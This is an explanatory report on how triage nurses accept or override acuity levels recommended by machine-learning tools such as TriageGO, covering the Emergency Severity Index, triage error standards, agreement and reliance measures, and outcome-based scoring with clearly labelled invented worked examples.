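# How triage nurses accept or override acuity levels recommended by machine learning

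## Triage levels, triage errors and software that suggests a level

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency as they arrive at a hospital emergency department. A nurse usually does this, within minutes, and records the result as an acuity level, which on most scales runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Some departments now use software that recommends a level. The nurse can accept the recommendation or override it by recording a different level, and the nurse's level determines the patient's place in the queue. Whether nurses sort patients better with the software than without it depends on how often they override it, whether they choose a more or less urgent level, and whether they are right when they do. Judging whether an override was right requires a definition of a wrong level, and researchers use more than one.

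Triage is short. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* (2024), a study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, it took 2.4 minutes on average and never more than five. The nurse finds out why the patient came in, takes a brief history, looks and listens, and measures vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen saturation. Laboratory results and scans mostly come later.

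*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes three routes through the department, depending on the patient's triage level. Patients at level 1 or 2, the high-acuity levels, have priority for immediate evaluation. Those at level 4 or 5 often go to a fast track, a separate area where staff treat minor problems quickly, sometimes without using a bed. Level 3 patients join the ordinary queue and wait longer.

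### The four decisions of the Emergency Severity Index

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in 1998. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, ESI doesn't tie each level to a maximum wait. An ESI level is supposed to describe only the patient's risk, so a level-2 patient remains level 2 even if they have to wait for a bed. The handbook warns against a "dangerous but not uncommon practice" in which colleagues press the triage nurse to lower a level because the department is full.

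The nurse works through four decision points, A to D, in a fixed order.

At point A, the nurse judges whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. These interventions include assisted breathing, a defibrillator shock and adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. A brain scan for a suspected stroke doesn't count because it is a test. If the patient needs such an intervention, the nurse assigns level 1 and the algorithm ends.

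Point B concerns dangers that may still develop. A patient goes to level 2 if the situation is high-risk, if confusion, lethargy or disorientation is new, or if pain or distress is severe. The handbook's examples include chest pain that suggests a heart attack in a stable patient, fever during chemotherapy, suicidal intent, and a needlestick injury in a health worker, for whom preventive drugs work only if started soon. Much of this is judgement. For example, a pain score of 7 out of 10 or higher only requires the nurse to consider level 2. A patient with an injured limb and a score of 10 can wait, with ice and painkillers, if the nerves and circulation are intact, but a patient with kidney stone pain should not wait. The handbook reports that nurses are about 43% accurate at this step, citing research on a machine-learning triage tool.

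The nurse moves to point C only if the answers at points A and B are both no. There, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the patient will use before a clinician can decide on discharge, admission or transfer. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Three different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Intravenous fluids, injected medicines and specialist consultations count as resources, but tablets, splints and repeat prescriptions don't.

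At point D, the nurse checks the vital signs and reconsiders the level if an adult's heart rate is above 100, breathing rate is above 20 or oxygen saturation is below 92%. The heart and breathing limits are different for children. The nurse does not have to change the level when a reading is beyond its limit. In one of the handbook's cases, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain, vomiting and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3. In another, a 72-year-old with chronic lung disease comes in with an infected cat bite. Her lung disease could explain her fast breathing and low oxygen, but so could sepsis, and her steroid inhaler may be masking the usual signs of sepsis, so she goes up to level 2.

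These rules make level 3 very large. A blood test and an X-ray are enough to move a patient up to level 3, but further tests can't move anyone higher. Only risk can, and risk is the hardest thing to judge in two minutes. The handbook's level-3 examples include a 22-year-old with pain in the right lower abdomen who may need a surgeon, and a 45-year-old whose leg swelled up after a 12-hour car journey.

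*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses put 61.4% of visits in level 3 and only 1.4% in levels 1 and 5 combined, so they were in effect using three levels rather than five. At the three departments Levin and colleagues studied, level 3 held 48.8% of visits before they began using a machine-learning tool. Two developers of such tools wrote in ACEP Now (2023), an emergency physicians' magazine, that level 3 usually holds 50 to 70% of visits.

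### Under-triage, over-triage and who pays

Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition warrants. Over-triage is the opposite error.

An under-triaged patient waits behind people who are less ill, and the length of the extra wait depends on the disease. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) compared under-triaged with correctly triaged patients who had one of three emergencies, adjusting for age, vital signs, other illnesses and other factors. Among patients with an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, those who were under-triaged waited 8.9 minutes longer for a doctor to order the chest scan and 17.6 minutes longer for an order for a drug to slow the heart. They also spent 64 minutes longer in the department. An hour's delay matters because earlier research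 put mortality from dissections near the heart at 0.5 to 2% for every hour after symptoms begin.

For patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, the scan order came only 2.4 minutes later, which may not matter clinically. The order for blood-pressure medicine came 33.3 minutes later, but doctors are unsure how much this medicine helps.

For one common type of heart attack, the triage level made practically no difference. Triage nurses in those hospitals follow a protocol for a rapid electrocardiogram, and the median patient had one ordered in under five minutes whatever the level. A good protocol can evidently make up for a wrong level, at least where one cheap test identifies the disease.

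Over-triage affects other patients. Brooks (2024), in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, explains that patients who could have gone to the fast track enter the main stream instead, so sicker patients wait longer for a room. Over-triage may also lead doctors to order more tests and admit more people. The argument is plausible, but Brooks gives no measured delay like those that exist for under-triage.

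Under-triage and over-triage also trade off. A nurse who gave level 2 to every doubtful patient would under-triage almost nobody but would over-triage many, so level 2 would soon do little to distinguish urgent patients from the rest.

### Two standards of correctness

Identifying a triage error requires a standard for the correct level. One standard is the level an expert would assign using the same scale. Researchers give nurses written cases, or have experienced clinicians reread the charts, and count how often the nurses' levels match the experts'. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that, by this standard, nurses assign the correct ESI level 59% of the time.

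The alternative is to look at what happened to the patient afterwards. The simplest version uses the critical-care outcome, on the assumption that a patient who went to intensive care or died in hospital should have been high acuity. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, point out that there is no generally accepted reference standard for urgency, and that researchers use early death and intensive-care admission as stand-ins.

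Sax and colleagues built a more detailed outcome rule for their 2023 study. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses ranked treatments by how critical they were, and a program searched each visit's electronic record for those treatments and counted the resources used. The rule classified level-3 patients as under-triaged if they received one of the more critical treatments, and level-2 or level-3 patients as over-triaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resources. The same eight clinicians checked 200 charts without seeing the program's classifications, and their judgments matched 96% of those classifications.

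The expert and outcome standards can lead to different judgments of the same triage decision, in either direction. Suppose a man with diabetes arrives unresponsive because of very low blood sugar. The handbook lists low blood sugar among its level-1 criteria and dextrose, a sugar solution, among its lifesaving drugs. The nurse records level 1, a colleague gives the dextrose, and the man wakes up and goes home that afternoon. An expert would call level 1 correct because, under the handbook, the likelihood of discharge has no bearing on it. But a study that relies on the critical-care outcome would count him as over-triaged because he neither died nor went to intensive care.

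Suppose the same man walks in a month later, alert, with abdominal pain and normal vital signs, and the nurse records level 3. Three hours later, still waiting and not having eaten, he becomes shaky and confused and needs dextrose again. Nothing in the triage note was wrong, but under the 2023 rule his visit counts as under-triage because he needed dextrose.

Cases like the second are probably not rare. Dextrose accounted for 11,984 of the under-triaged level-3 visits in the 2023 data, and more than half of those patients were taking insulin or a related drug that lowers blood sugar. Some may have arrived with low blood sugar that the nurse missed, and others may have developed it in the waiting room. Sax and colleagues suggest that such patients might do better at level 2, where someone would check their sugar or feed them sooner. This is a reasonable proposal to change the scale, but it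 is not evidence that nurses misapplied it.

The outcome rule has also mislabelled real patients at the top of the scale. In the 2025 study of three emergencies, ambulance crews diagnosed some heart attacks before arrival and alerted the hospital's cardiac team. Nurses rightly gave these patients level 1. Some then passed through the department so quickly that they received no critical treatment there, and the program labelled them over-triaged. When two physicians reread a sample of charts, they agreed with fewer than half of the over-triage labels, and Sax and colleagues dropped those visits from the analysis. The physicians agreed with more than 95% of the other labels.

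### How often triage goes wrong

By the 2023 rule, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of the 5.3 million visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. Earlier studies had put ESI mistriage between 12% and 45%, depending on the definition.

The one-in-three figure that people quote needs careful interpretation because it compares nurses' decisions with what they would have chosen had they known exactly what each patient would go on to need. It also probably overstates over-triage. The program left specialist consultations and simple procedures such as stitches out of its resource count because the hospitals did not record them consistently. And some patients belong in level 2 whatever resources they use. The health worker with the needlestick may need only blood tests and tablets, which count as one resource, so the program would score a correct level 2 as an error. Sax and colleagues separated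 out the errors they considered meaningful, such as assigning level 3 to a patient who needed a critical treatment or level 2 to a patient who needed no resources. Meaningful under-triage occurred in about 1.1% of all visits and meaningful over-triage in 7%.

Nurses had given a high-acuity level to only 66% of the patients who received one of the more critical treatments at any point in their stay. They did better with the most obvious emergencies, where a lifesaving intervention or an equally urgent step came within the first hour, but 14% of those patients had still been assigned levels 3 to 5. After adjustment, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients, and people on insulin or similar drugs had a 30% higher risk than people not taking them.

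Newer estimates vary with the measure used and the patients studied. Wandl and colleagues pooled 27 studies of 510,777 patients, published up to early 2025, and found that ESI identified about 82% of patients who soon died and about the same share of those who went to intensive care. It missed roughly one critically ill patient in five, fewer than the one in three at Kaiser, though the outcomes differed from Kaiser's and the individual studies ranged from 46% to 100% for deaths. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports 23.6% under-triage with ESI at a single site, about seven times the Kaiser rate.

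Triage appears less accurate for children. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026) covers 74,564 behavioural health visits and classes 57.1% as over-triaged, 8.5% as under-triaged and 34.4% as correct. If its definitions depend on tests and treatments, as the Kaiser rule does, some of the apparent over-triage may have the same cause as in the needlestick example, since a suicidal child belongs in level 2 but may need few tests.

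The Kaiser data come from version 4 of ESI. Version 5 appeared in 2023 with clearer guidance on levels 1 and 2, and Sax and colleagues caution against applying their figures to it.

### Three kinds of software

Developers have responded to these errors with software that suggests a level. Machine-learning tools such as TriageGO, from Johns Hopkins, estimate each patient's risk from the data the nurse has just entered and show a recommended level for every patient. KATE, from the company Mednition, also uses machine learning but alerts the nurse only when its level differs from the nurse's. Older computerized scales, such as the Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale, use fixed rules, not machine learning, to assign a level from the complaint and findings the nurse enters, and the nurse may override it.

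According to Brooks, TriageGO, the Johns Hopkins tool, derives its levels from predicted outcomes and has essentially replaced ESI in the hospitals there, while KATE helps nurses apply ESI. A nurse who overrides TriageGO to follow the ESI handbook may therefore be right by the expert standard but wrong by the outcome standard.

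## How agreement and overrides are measured

Counting overrides takes two entries per patient: the recommended level and the final level. In any group of N patients, some have matching levels (M), some have a final level more urgent than the recommended one (U), and the rest have a less urgent one (D). The basic measures follow directly:

Agreement rate = M / N

Override rate = (U + D) / N = 1 − agreement rate

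Upward share = U / (U + D)

Downward share = D / (U + D)

A study can report upward and downward overrides as shares of all overrides or as rates among all patients. "Ten percent upward" could mean either, so a reader has to check which denominator the study used. The direction is also easy to misread, because an upward override raises the urgency but lowers the acuity number, for example from 3 to 2.

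Researchers often merge the five levels into three bands before counting agreements. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, a study from Brazil, merges them because the bands match the three routes patients take through the department. Merging hides any change within a band, such as from level 5 to level 4, so agreement on three bands is always at least as high as agreement on five levels.

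### A worked example

In an invented example, a tool recommends an acuity level for each of 1,000 patients, putting 250 in the high band (levels 1 and 2), 400 in the middle band (level 3) and 350 in the low band (levels 4 and 5). The nurses see each recommendation and then record a final level.

| Tool's band | Nurse: high | Nurse: middle | Nurse: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 230 | 20 | 0 | 250 |
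| Middle | 40 | 340 | 20 | 400 |
| Low | 5 | 65 | 280 | 350 |
| Total | 275 | 425 | 300 | 1,000 |

The nurses kept the tool's band for 850 of the 1,000 patients (230 + 340 + 280), so the agreement rate is 85% and the override rate is 15%. Of the 150 overrides, 110, or 73%, were upward (40 + 65 + 5) and 40 were downward (20 + 20).

The 73% upward share partly reflects where the tool put its patients. Nurses can only move low-band patients up and high-band patients down, so a tool that puts most patients in the low band will get mostly upward overrides even if nurses have no leaning either way. The middle band is a fairer test because nurses can move those patients in either direction. In this example, they moved 40 middle-band patients up and 20 down, so they leaned towards urgency by two to one rather than nearly three to one.

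### Correcting for chance

Some agreement would occur even if nurses handed out levels at random in their usual proportions. Cohen's kappa removes it:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding up the products gives chance agreement, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains. Here it is (0.25 × 0.275) + (0.40 × 0.425) + (0.35 × 0.30), or about 0.34. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.77. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

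*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* also describes a definition of chance agreement in which each rater picks every category with equal probability. The choice of definition hardly matters in the example, because the three bands are of similar size, but it matters a lot on a real five-level scale. If two raters each put 61.4% of patients in level 3, as the Kaiser nurses did, they will agree on level 3 for about 38% of patients by chance alone. Assuming equal probabilities would put chance agreement across all five levels at only 20%.

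Many triage studies report a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, a one-band disagreement carries a penalty of 1 and a two-band disagreement a penalty of 4. The penalties for the 150 overrides in the example total 165, against 1,170 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 165/1,170, or 0.86. *Performance of a three-level triage scale in live triage encounters*, a study from Hong Kong, reports both weighted and unweighted kappa, with the weighted value higher.

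Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that weighted kappa plays down one-category disagreements and so overstates how reliable triage scales are. The objection is strong for overrides. Moving a patient from level 2 to level 3 can replace an immediate bed with a wait of hours, but quadratic weights treat it the same as a move from level 4 to level 5, which may change very little.

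Kappa is suited to two raters who judge the same patients independently, which a nurse who has just read the recommendation can't do. A nurse who copied every recommendation without assessing the patients would have a kappa of 1.

### Agreement is not influence

An agreement rate of 85% doesn't show that the tool changed anyone's mind. The nurses might have chosen the same levels without it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that the person's own judgment differs from it. This excludes patients on whom the nurse and the tool would have agreed anyway, because nobody can tell from those cases whether the nurse followed the tool or their own judgment.

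To apply the definition directly, a researcher needs to know what the nurse judged before the recommendation appeared. Laboratory studies usually collect this initial judgment. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 had people decide, see the advice, then decide again. If a triage tool shows its level before the nurse chooses one, there is no record of the nurse's initial judgment.

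The alternative is to compare nurses who see the recommendation with similar nurses, triaging similar patients, who don't. Suppose that nurses working blind would have matched the tool for 60% of patients. They would have disagreed on the other 40%, and with the display in place they disagree on only 15%. The display has closed this net share of the disagreements:

Net influence = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, or 62.5%

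The formula has the same form as kappa, with blind agreement in place of chance agreement. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic to experiments in which one group saw AI advice and another didn't. For each case, they divide the actual change in people's answers by the potential change, separately for correct and incorrect advice.

Nurses who could not see the tool's recommendation would have disagreed with it on 400 patients, and showing it reduced that number by a net 250. Nurses may have switched to the tool's level for exactly 250 patients, or they may have switched for 270 and moved away from it for 20 others because seeing the recommendation made them look again and notice something.

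The estimated effect of displaying the tool's recommendation also depends heavily on how often nurses would have matched it without seeing it. If they would have matched it 75% of the time, an observed agreement rate of 85% means the display eliminated 40% of the disagreements. If they would have matched it 85% of the time, the display eliminated none. An agreement rate published without this blind comparison is compatible with either result.

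People's final agreement with an AI can be much higher than the rate at which they switch to its answer after disagreeing. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfake videos. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. These figures imply final agreement of roughly 76%, although people switched to the AI's answer in fewer than three out of ten disagreements. None of the ten tasks was triage, so the results may not apply to triage nurses.

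### Scoring overrides by outcome

A researcher can test whether the nurses were right by scoring the recommended levels and the final levels against the same outcome and seeing which scored better. None of the measures described so far shows this.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 invented patients later had a critical-care outcome. The tool had put 40 of them in the high band, so its detection rate (sensitivity) was 80%. The nurses moved 45 patients into the high band, including 6 of the 10 the tool had missed, and moved 20 out, including 1 of the 40 it had caught. After these changes, 40 + 6 − 1 = 45 of the 50 were in the high band, a detection rate of 90%.

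This improvement came with an increase in the high band from 250 patients to 275. Calling more patients urgent can raise detection by itself, so the fair comparison is with the tool when its high band is the same size. If the tool would also catch 45 of the 50 with its threshold lowered to put 275 patients in the high band, the nurses' judgment achieved nothing that a different setting wouldn't have. Twenty-five extra patients picked at random from outside the high band would include only about 0.3 critical-care patients on average, so catching five more requires some information about who is at risk, but the tool may have had that information too.

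The override rate alone doesn't show whether overrides helped, because which patients nurses move matters more than how many. Had the nurses made 45 upward and 20 downward moves at random, they would on average have gained 0.6 critical-care patients and lost 3.2, and detection would have fallen to about 75%. Guo and colleagues separate the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from following it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Their benchmark is the best a rational person could do with the information available at the time, which is fairer to a nurse than perfect hindsight.

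In the example, 85 of the 150 overrides moved patients between the middle and low bands, so they can't affect this score. Judging them requires another outcome, such as hospital admission or the resources a patient used. The whole improvement also comes from only seven patients, six gained and one lost. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. A study needs many thousands of visits before such a difference means much.

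Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma*, studied 45,364 visits by injured children to six emergency departments that use the computerized Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale. They used statistical models to predict each child's outcomes, once with the software's levels and once with the nurses' final levels. For two of the outcomes, they report the C-statistic, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't, with 0.5 being no better than chance. Using the nurses' final levels instead of the software's raised the C-statistic from 0.75 to 0.77 for hospital admission and from 0.84 to 0.85 for emergency surgery.

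Those gains are small, but nurses had changed only about one level in 40, so large gains were hardly possible. The models also included age, sex, type of hospital and means of arrival, so the C-statistics don't measure the triage levels alone. And because a C-statistic summarises the whole scale, it doesn't show how many sick children the overrides moved into or out of the high band, which is what a department would most want to know.

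### The level changes the outcome

The triage level determines how soon a doctor sees the patient, and the delay can affect the patient's outcome. Scoring by outcome leaves out this effect because it treats the level only as a prediction.

Woodworth and Holmes, in *Just a Minute*, studied 187,149 visits to a large urban emergency department in the United States. Triage nurses there assigned levels but gave no treatment, and patients were matched with nurses more or less by chance. To tell strict nurses from lenient ones, Woodworth and Holmes used sprained ankles, which are easy to recognise and much alike. They classed a nurse as strict if the nurse's median level for sprained ankles was 4 or higher. Patients at levels 2 and 3 waited about nine minutes longer if they met a strict nurse. From such differences, Woodworth and Holmes estimated that an extra hour of waiting raised the cost of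 the whole hospital stay by 21% for these patients and by 30% for patients at levels 1 and 2. They found no clear effect at levels 3 and 4.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The estimate per hour is a long extrapolation from differences of a few minutes. Woodworth and Holmes also split patients by the acuity level they received, which depends on how strict the nurse was, so the groups may not have been quite alike. The direction is still plausible, because sick people who wait get sicker and need more care.

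When an override is correct, the care that follows can remove the evidence that it was correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this problem for software that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see the warning and give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure does not fall, and the model then appears to have overestimated the risk.

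The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose that 8 of the 45 patients whom nurses moved into the high band were heading for intensive care, and that prompt treatment kept 2 of them out of it. In the records, 6 appear as successes and the other 2 look like over-triage. Without that treatment, there would have been 52 critical-care patients. The tool identified 40 of them (77%) and the nurses 47 (90%), so the nurses' true advantage was over 13 percentage points rather than the 10 in the records.

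The same bias affects the tool's correct recommendations. If the tool puts a patient in the high band, the nurse agrees, and early treatment works, the visit counts against both of them. So the bias doesn't consistently favour the nurse or the tool, and correcting for it requires an estimate of how much earlier treatment helps.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that acting on a model's predictions can harm a group of patients while the model continues to separate high-risk from low-risk patients well, because the harm helps bring about the predicted outcome. Good scores after a tool goes into use therefore don't prove that it benefits patients.

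### Admission is a decision

An outcome that combines death with intensive care depends partly on clinicians' decisions, because they choose who receives intensive care. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of Covid-19 models, points out that a model trained on "death or intensive care" gives a high risk both to patients in imminent danger and to the kinds of patients whom doctors were already choosing for intensive care. The same problem applies to a triage tool trained on the critical-care outcome. If a hospital seldom sends very frail patients to intensive care, the tool may learn to rate them as less urgent. A nurse who overrides the tool to give such a patient a more urgent level will then look wrong by the outcome standard unless the patient dies.

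Ordinary hospital admission depends even more on local habits. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a systematic review, found that hospitals admitted from 3% to 33% of level-4 patients and from none to 17% of level-5 patients. Local habits can't explain the whole range, because the studies used different triage scales and their patients differed in age. But if admission is the test of a correct override, raising a patient from level 4 to level 3 might count as correct in a hospital that admitted the patient and as an error in one that would have sent the same patient home.

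The final level may also influence the decision to admit. In the hospitals that Liu and colleagues studied, doctors saw the children in order of final level and could read the software's original level in the notes. If a more urgent level makes a doctor slightly readier to admit, then raising the level makes admission more likely and lowering it makes admission less likely. The final levels will then predict admission better than the recommended ones even if the nurses' changes were arbitrary. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect in triage. The level has less influence on emergency surgery, since few surgeons would operate on a child because of a triage level.

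### Tools that only warn

Tools such as KATE, which only alert the nurse to a disagreement, need a different denominator. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on reliance, sets out the two formulas that are easiest to confuse:

Agreement fraction = decisions that match the system / all decisions

Switch fraction = decisions changed to match the system / decisions with initial disagreement

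In a second version of the example, with the same 1,000 patients, the tool warns nurses only when their level differs from its own. The nurses choose their levels first and match the tool for 600 patients, so the other 400 produce warnings. The nurses change to the tool's level for 250 of these and keep their own for 150. They have rejected 37.5% of the warnings, but their final levels differ from the tool's for 15% of all patients, as in the first version. The rejection rate is higher because it leaves out the 600 patients who produced no warning. A 37.5% rejection rate for a warning tool and a 15% override rate for a tool that advises on every patient therefore don't show that nurses trust the warning tool less.

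With a warning tool, the nurse's first choice is on record, so researchers can observe the switch fraction directly instead of estimating it from a separate group of nurses who don't see the recommendation.

How to interpret outcome scores also depends on the type of tool. When a tool recommends a level for every patient, the baseline is the tool's own performance, so a rise in detection from 80% to 90% is due to the nurses. If the tool only warns nurses, any rise is measured from their first choice and is due to the warnings.

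## TriageGO, which recommends a level for every patient

TriageGO began as a research project at Johns Hopkins University, where its developers first called it HopScore and later e-triage. StoCastic, a start-up linked to the university, developed it further, and the Danaher group acquired it in late 2022, according to *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025), a news release from Radiometer, the Danaher company that now markets it. Two of the Johns Hopkins researchers, Scott Levin and Gabor Kelen, are entitled to royalties on the technology, according to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins develops electronic triage tool to better prioritize ED patients*. These financial interests matter because nearly all the published figures on how nurses use the tool come from its developers or from studies they helped to write.

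### From vital signs to a recommended level

The nurse gathers the same information as under ESI. Levin and colleagues list the patient's age, sex, means of arrival and chief complaint, plus heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic (upper) blood pressure. The software adds any active medical problems from the electronic record. If the record contains no history, the model treats the patient's medical problems as unknown, not as absent. Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician and co-developer, told Brooks that the calculation runs when the nurse moves to the next screen.

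A hypothetical 68-year-old woman arrives by ambulance, short of breath. Her heart rate is 104, her breathing rate is 24, her oxygen saturation is 93%, and her record lists heart failure. From these data, the tool estimates her probabilities of the critical-care outcome, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. The developers define emergency surgery as an operation within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next.

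*Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2017) tested a version of TriageGO on 172,726 past visits. This version was a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the patient, such as whether the breathing rate is above 22, and gives an estimate based on earlier patients with the same answers. The trees differ because each was trained on a different random sample of visits. The forest averages their estimates, which makes its result steadier than any single tree's.

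Suppose the forest gives the woman a 9% risk of the critical-care outcome, a 0.5% risk of emergency surgery and a 58% chance of admission. The software turns these three numbers into one level. The risks of critical care and emergency surgery determine whether a patient goes to level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the chance of admission determines whether the level is 3, 4 or 5. The maker's white paper, *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED by Assigning 56% More Patients*, includes a diagram of this step but omits the cut-offs as proprietary, so the ones below are invented.

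| Predicted risk | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Critical care or emergency surgery 25% or more | 1 |
| Critical care or emergency surgery 6% to under 25% | 2 |
| Both under 6%, admission 15% or more | 3 |
| Both under 6%, admission 2% to under 15% | 4 |
| Both under 6%, admission under 2% | 5 |

The woman's 9% risk of needing critical care puts her at level 2. Under ESI, the tests she needs would have put her at level 3, and the nurse would then have had to decide whether to move her up because of her fast heart and breathing rates.

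For less urgent patients, ESI levels depend on how much work a patient will require, while TriageGO's depend on the likelihood of admission. A healthy 24-year-old with a cough and a mild fever may need a blood test and a chest X-ray, which makes him level 3 under ESI. If his chance of admission is 3%, the invented cut-offs make him level 4, however many tests he needs. Sophia Henry, the triage coordinator at Johns Hopkins, says in the white paper that nurses there now think about the likelihood of admission instead of the work a patient will require.

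The cut-offs also determine how many patients the tool recommends for each level. The white paper compares a "targeted acuity distribution" for TriageGO with the old ESI distribution, so the developers evidently chose their cut-offs to produce a particular spread of patients. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department*, Levin described the aim as helping nurses to identify a larger group of low-risk patients with confidence. A smaller level 3 is therefore partly a design decision. If level 3 shrinks after a hospital installs the tool, nurses are following its recommendations, but the patients moved out of level 3 may or may not be getting the right level.

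Each hospital gets its own model, trained on its own patients, because the same fact can mean different things in different places. Levin gives the example of arrival by ambulance. At Howard County General Hospital, a community hospital in Maryland, it usually means the patient is quite sick compared with the others. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in the city, it may mean only that someone needed a ride and a meal.

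### What the nurse sees and can change

The recommended level appears in the acuity section of the electronic record, with a short explanation in plain language. The software builds the explanation from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the winnings are the gap between this patient's predicted risk and the average patient's, and the players are the inputs. If the average risk of critical care is 2% and the woman's is 9%, the software divides 7 percentage points among her inputs. Her breathing rate might add 3 points, heart failure 2, oxygen saturation 1.5 and age 1, while her remaining inputs subtract 0.5. The software puts the main contributions into words, so the nurse reads that fast breathing and heart failure raised the level.

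Such an explanation shows how the model calculated the level, but it doesn't explain the illness. It also leaves out anything that was never entered. No input records whether the woman is grey and sweating, for example, and such observations are one of the main reasons nurses override the tool.

The nurse can agree with the recommendation or enter another level, and according to Radiometer's release, the clinician is responsible for the final choice. But Hinson told Brooks that most hospitals let the nurse go only one level above or below the recommendation.

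Detection of critically ill patients depends on who ends up in levels 1 and 2. Because nurses can change a recommendation by only one level, the only overrides that can affect the detection rate are those from level 3 up to level 2 and from level 2 down to level 3. The limit also hides how strongly a nurse disagrees. A nurse who thinks a patient recommended for level 4 belongs in level 2 can only enter level 3, so the record looks the same as if the nurse had thought level 3 was right.

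A nurse who overrides the tool can also record why. *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017), a trade article, describes this as a routine part of every override at Johns Hopkins Hospital and reports Levin's statement that the feedback had helped the developers improve the system. The maker's later white paper says only that nurses "can" enter a reason, so this step may have become optional. Comparing the reasons with the patients' outcomes would be a direct way to learn which kinds of override are worth making.

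### Agreement at Johns Hopkins

The same trade article contains the tool's best-known adherence figure, which comes from an interview with Levin and not from a published analysis. After about a year of use at Johns Hopkins Hospital, nurses were agreeing with the recommended level for 85% of patients and overriding it for 15%. The article doesn't give the number of patients, the period covered, or how many overrides were upward or downward. In Fierce Healthcare's *Johns Hopkins' electronic triage tool boosts ER efficiency, saves bed hours*, which reports on a conference presentation about the first year, Levin says only that nurses typically agree.

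The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded the project with a $300,000 grant from 2015 to 2018. Its project summary, *HopScore*, reports 80% agreement between the tool's recommendations and the ESI levels that nurses assigned. Nurses also accepted or overrode the recommendations, but the 80% doesn't measure how often they overrode them. The summary also doesn't report whether the overrides were to more or less urgent levels.

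Comparing the two percentages gives a rough indication of how much the display influenced nurses. If nurses chose their ESI levels without looking at the recommendation, 80% is the agreement to expect without the tool's help, and the rise to 85% means the display removed a quarter of the disagreements (5 points out of 20). But nurses who had already seen the recommendation may have let it influence their ESI levels too. In that case, agreement without the tool would have been below 80%, and the display's influence was larger. The levels also have different meanings in the two systems, so a nurse could sincerely give the same patient an ESI level of 3 and a TriageGO level of 4.

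The maker's white paper reports a similar figure, 70 to 85%, for the "inter-rater reliability" of triage with TriageGO, against less than 60% for ESI, and concludes that nurses have become more consistent. Two nurses who read the same recommendation before choosing a level will tend to agree with each other whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so the comparison can't show that they judge patients better.

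The change in assigned levels is better evidence of TriageGO's influence, although the published figures conflict. The trade article reports that level 3 fell from about 70% of patients to 50%, while the white paper reports a fall from between 65 and 70% to about 55%. Fierce Healthcare reports that level 3 fell by 17% and levels 4 and 5 rose by 56%, both in relative terms.

The smaller fall is more likely to be right. A 17% reduction from 67.5%, the middle of the white paper's range, gives 56%, which is close to the white paper's own figure. A drop from 70% to 50% would be a 29% reduction. Levin also said in the trade article that levels 4 and 5 had grown by "about 10%", which fits the 56% if he meant 10 percentage points, for example from 18% of patients to 28%. If level 3 had lost 20 points and levels 4 and 5 had gained only 10, the other 10 would have gone to levels 1 and 2, and nobody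 reports such a large increase in those levels.

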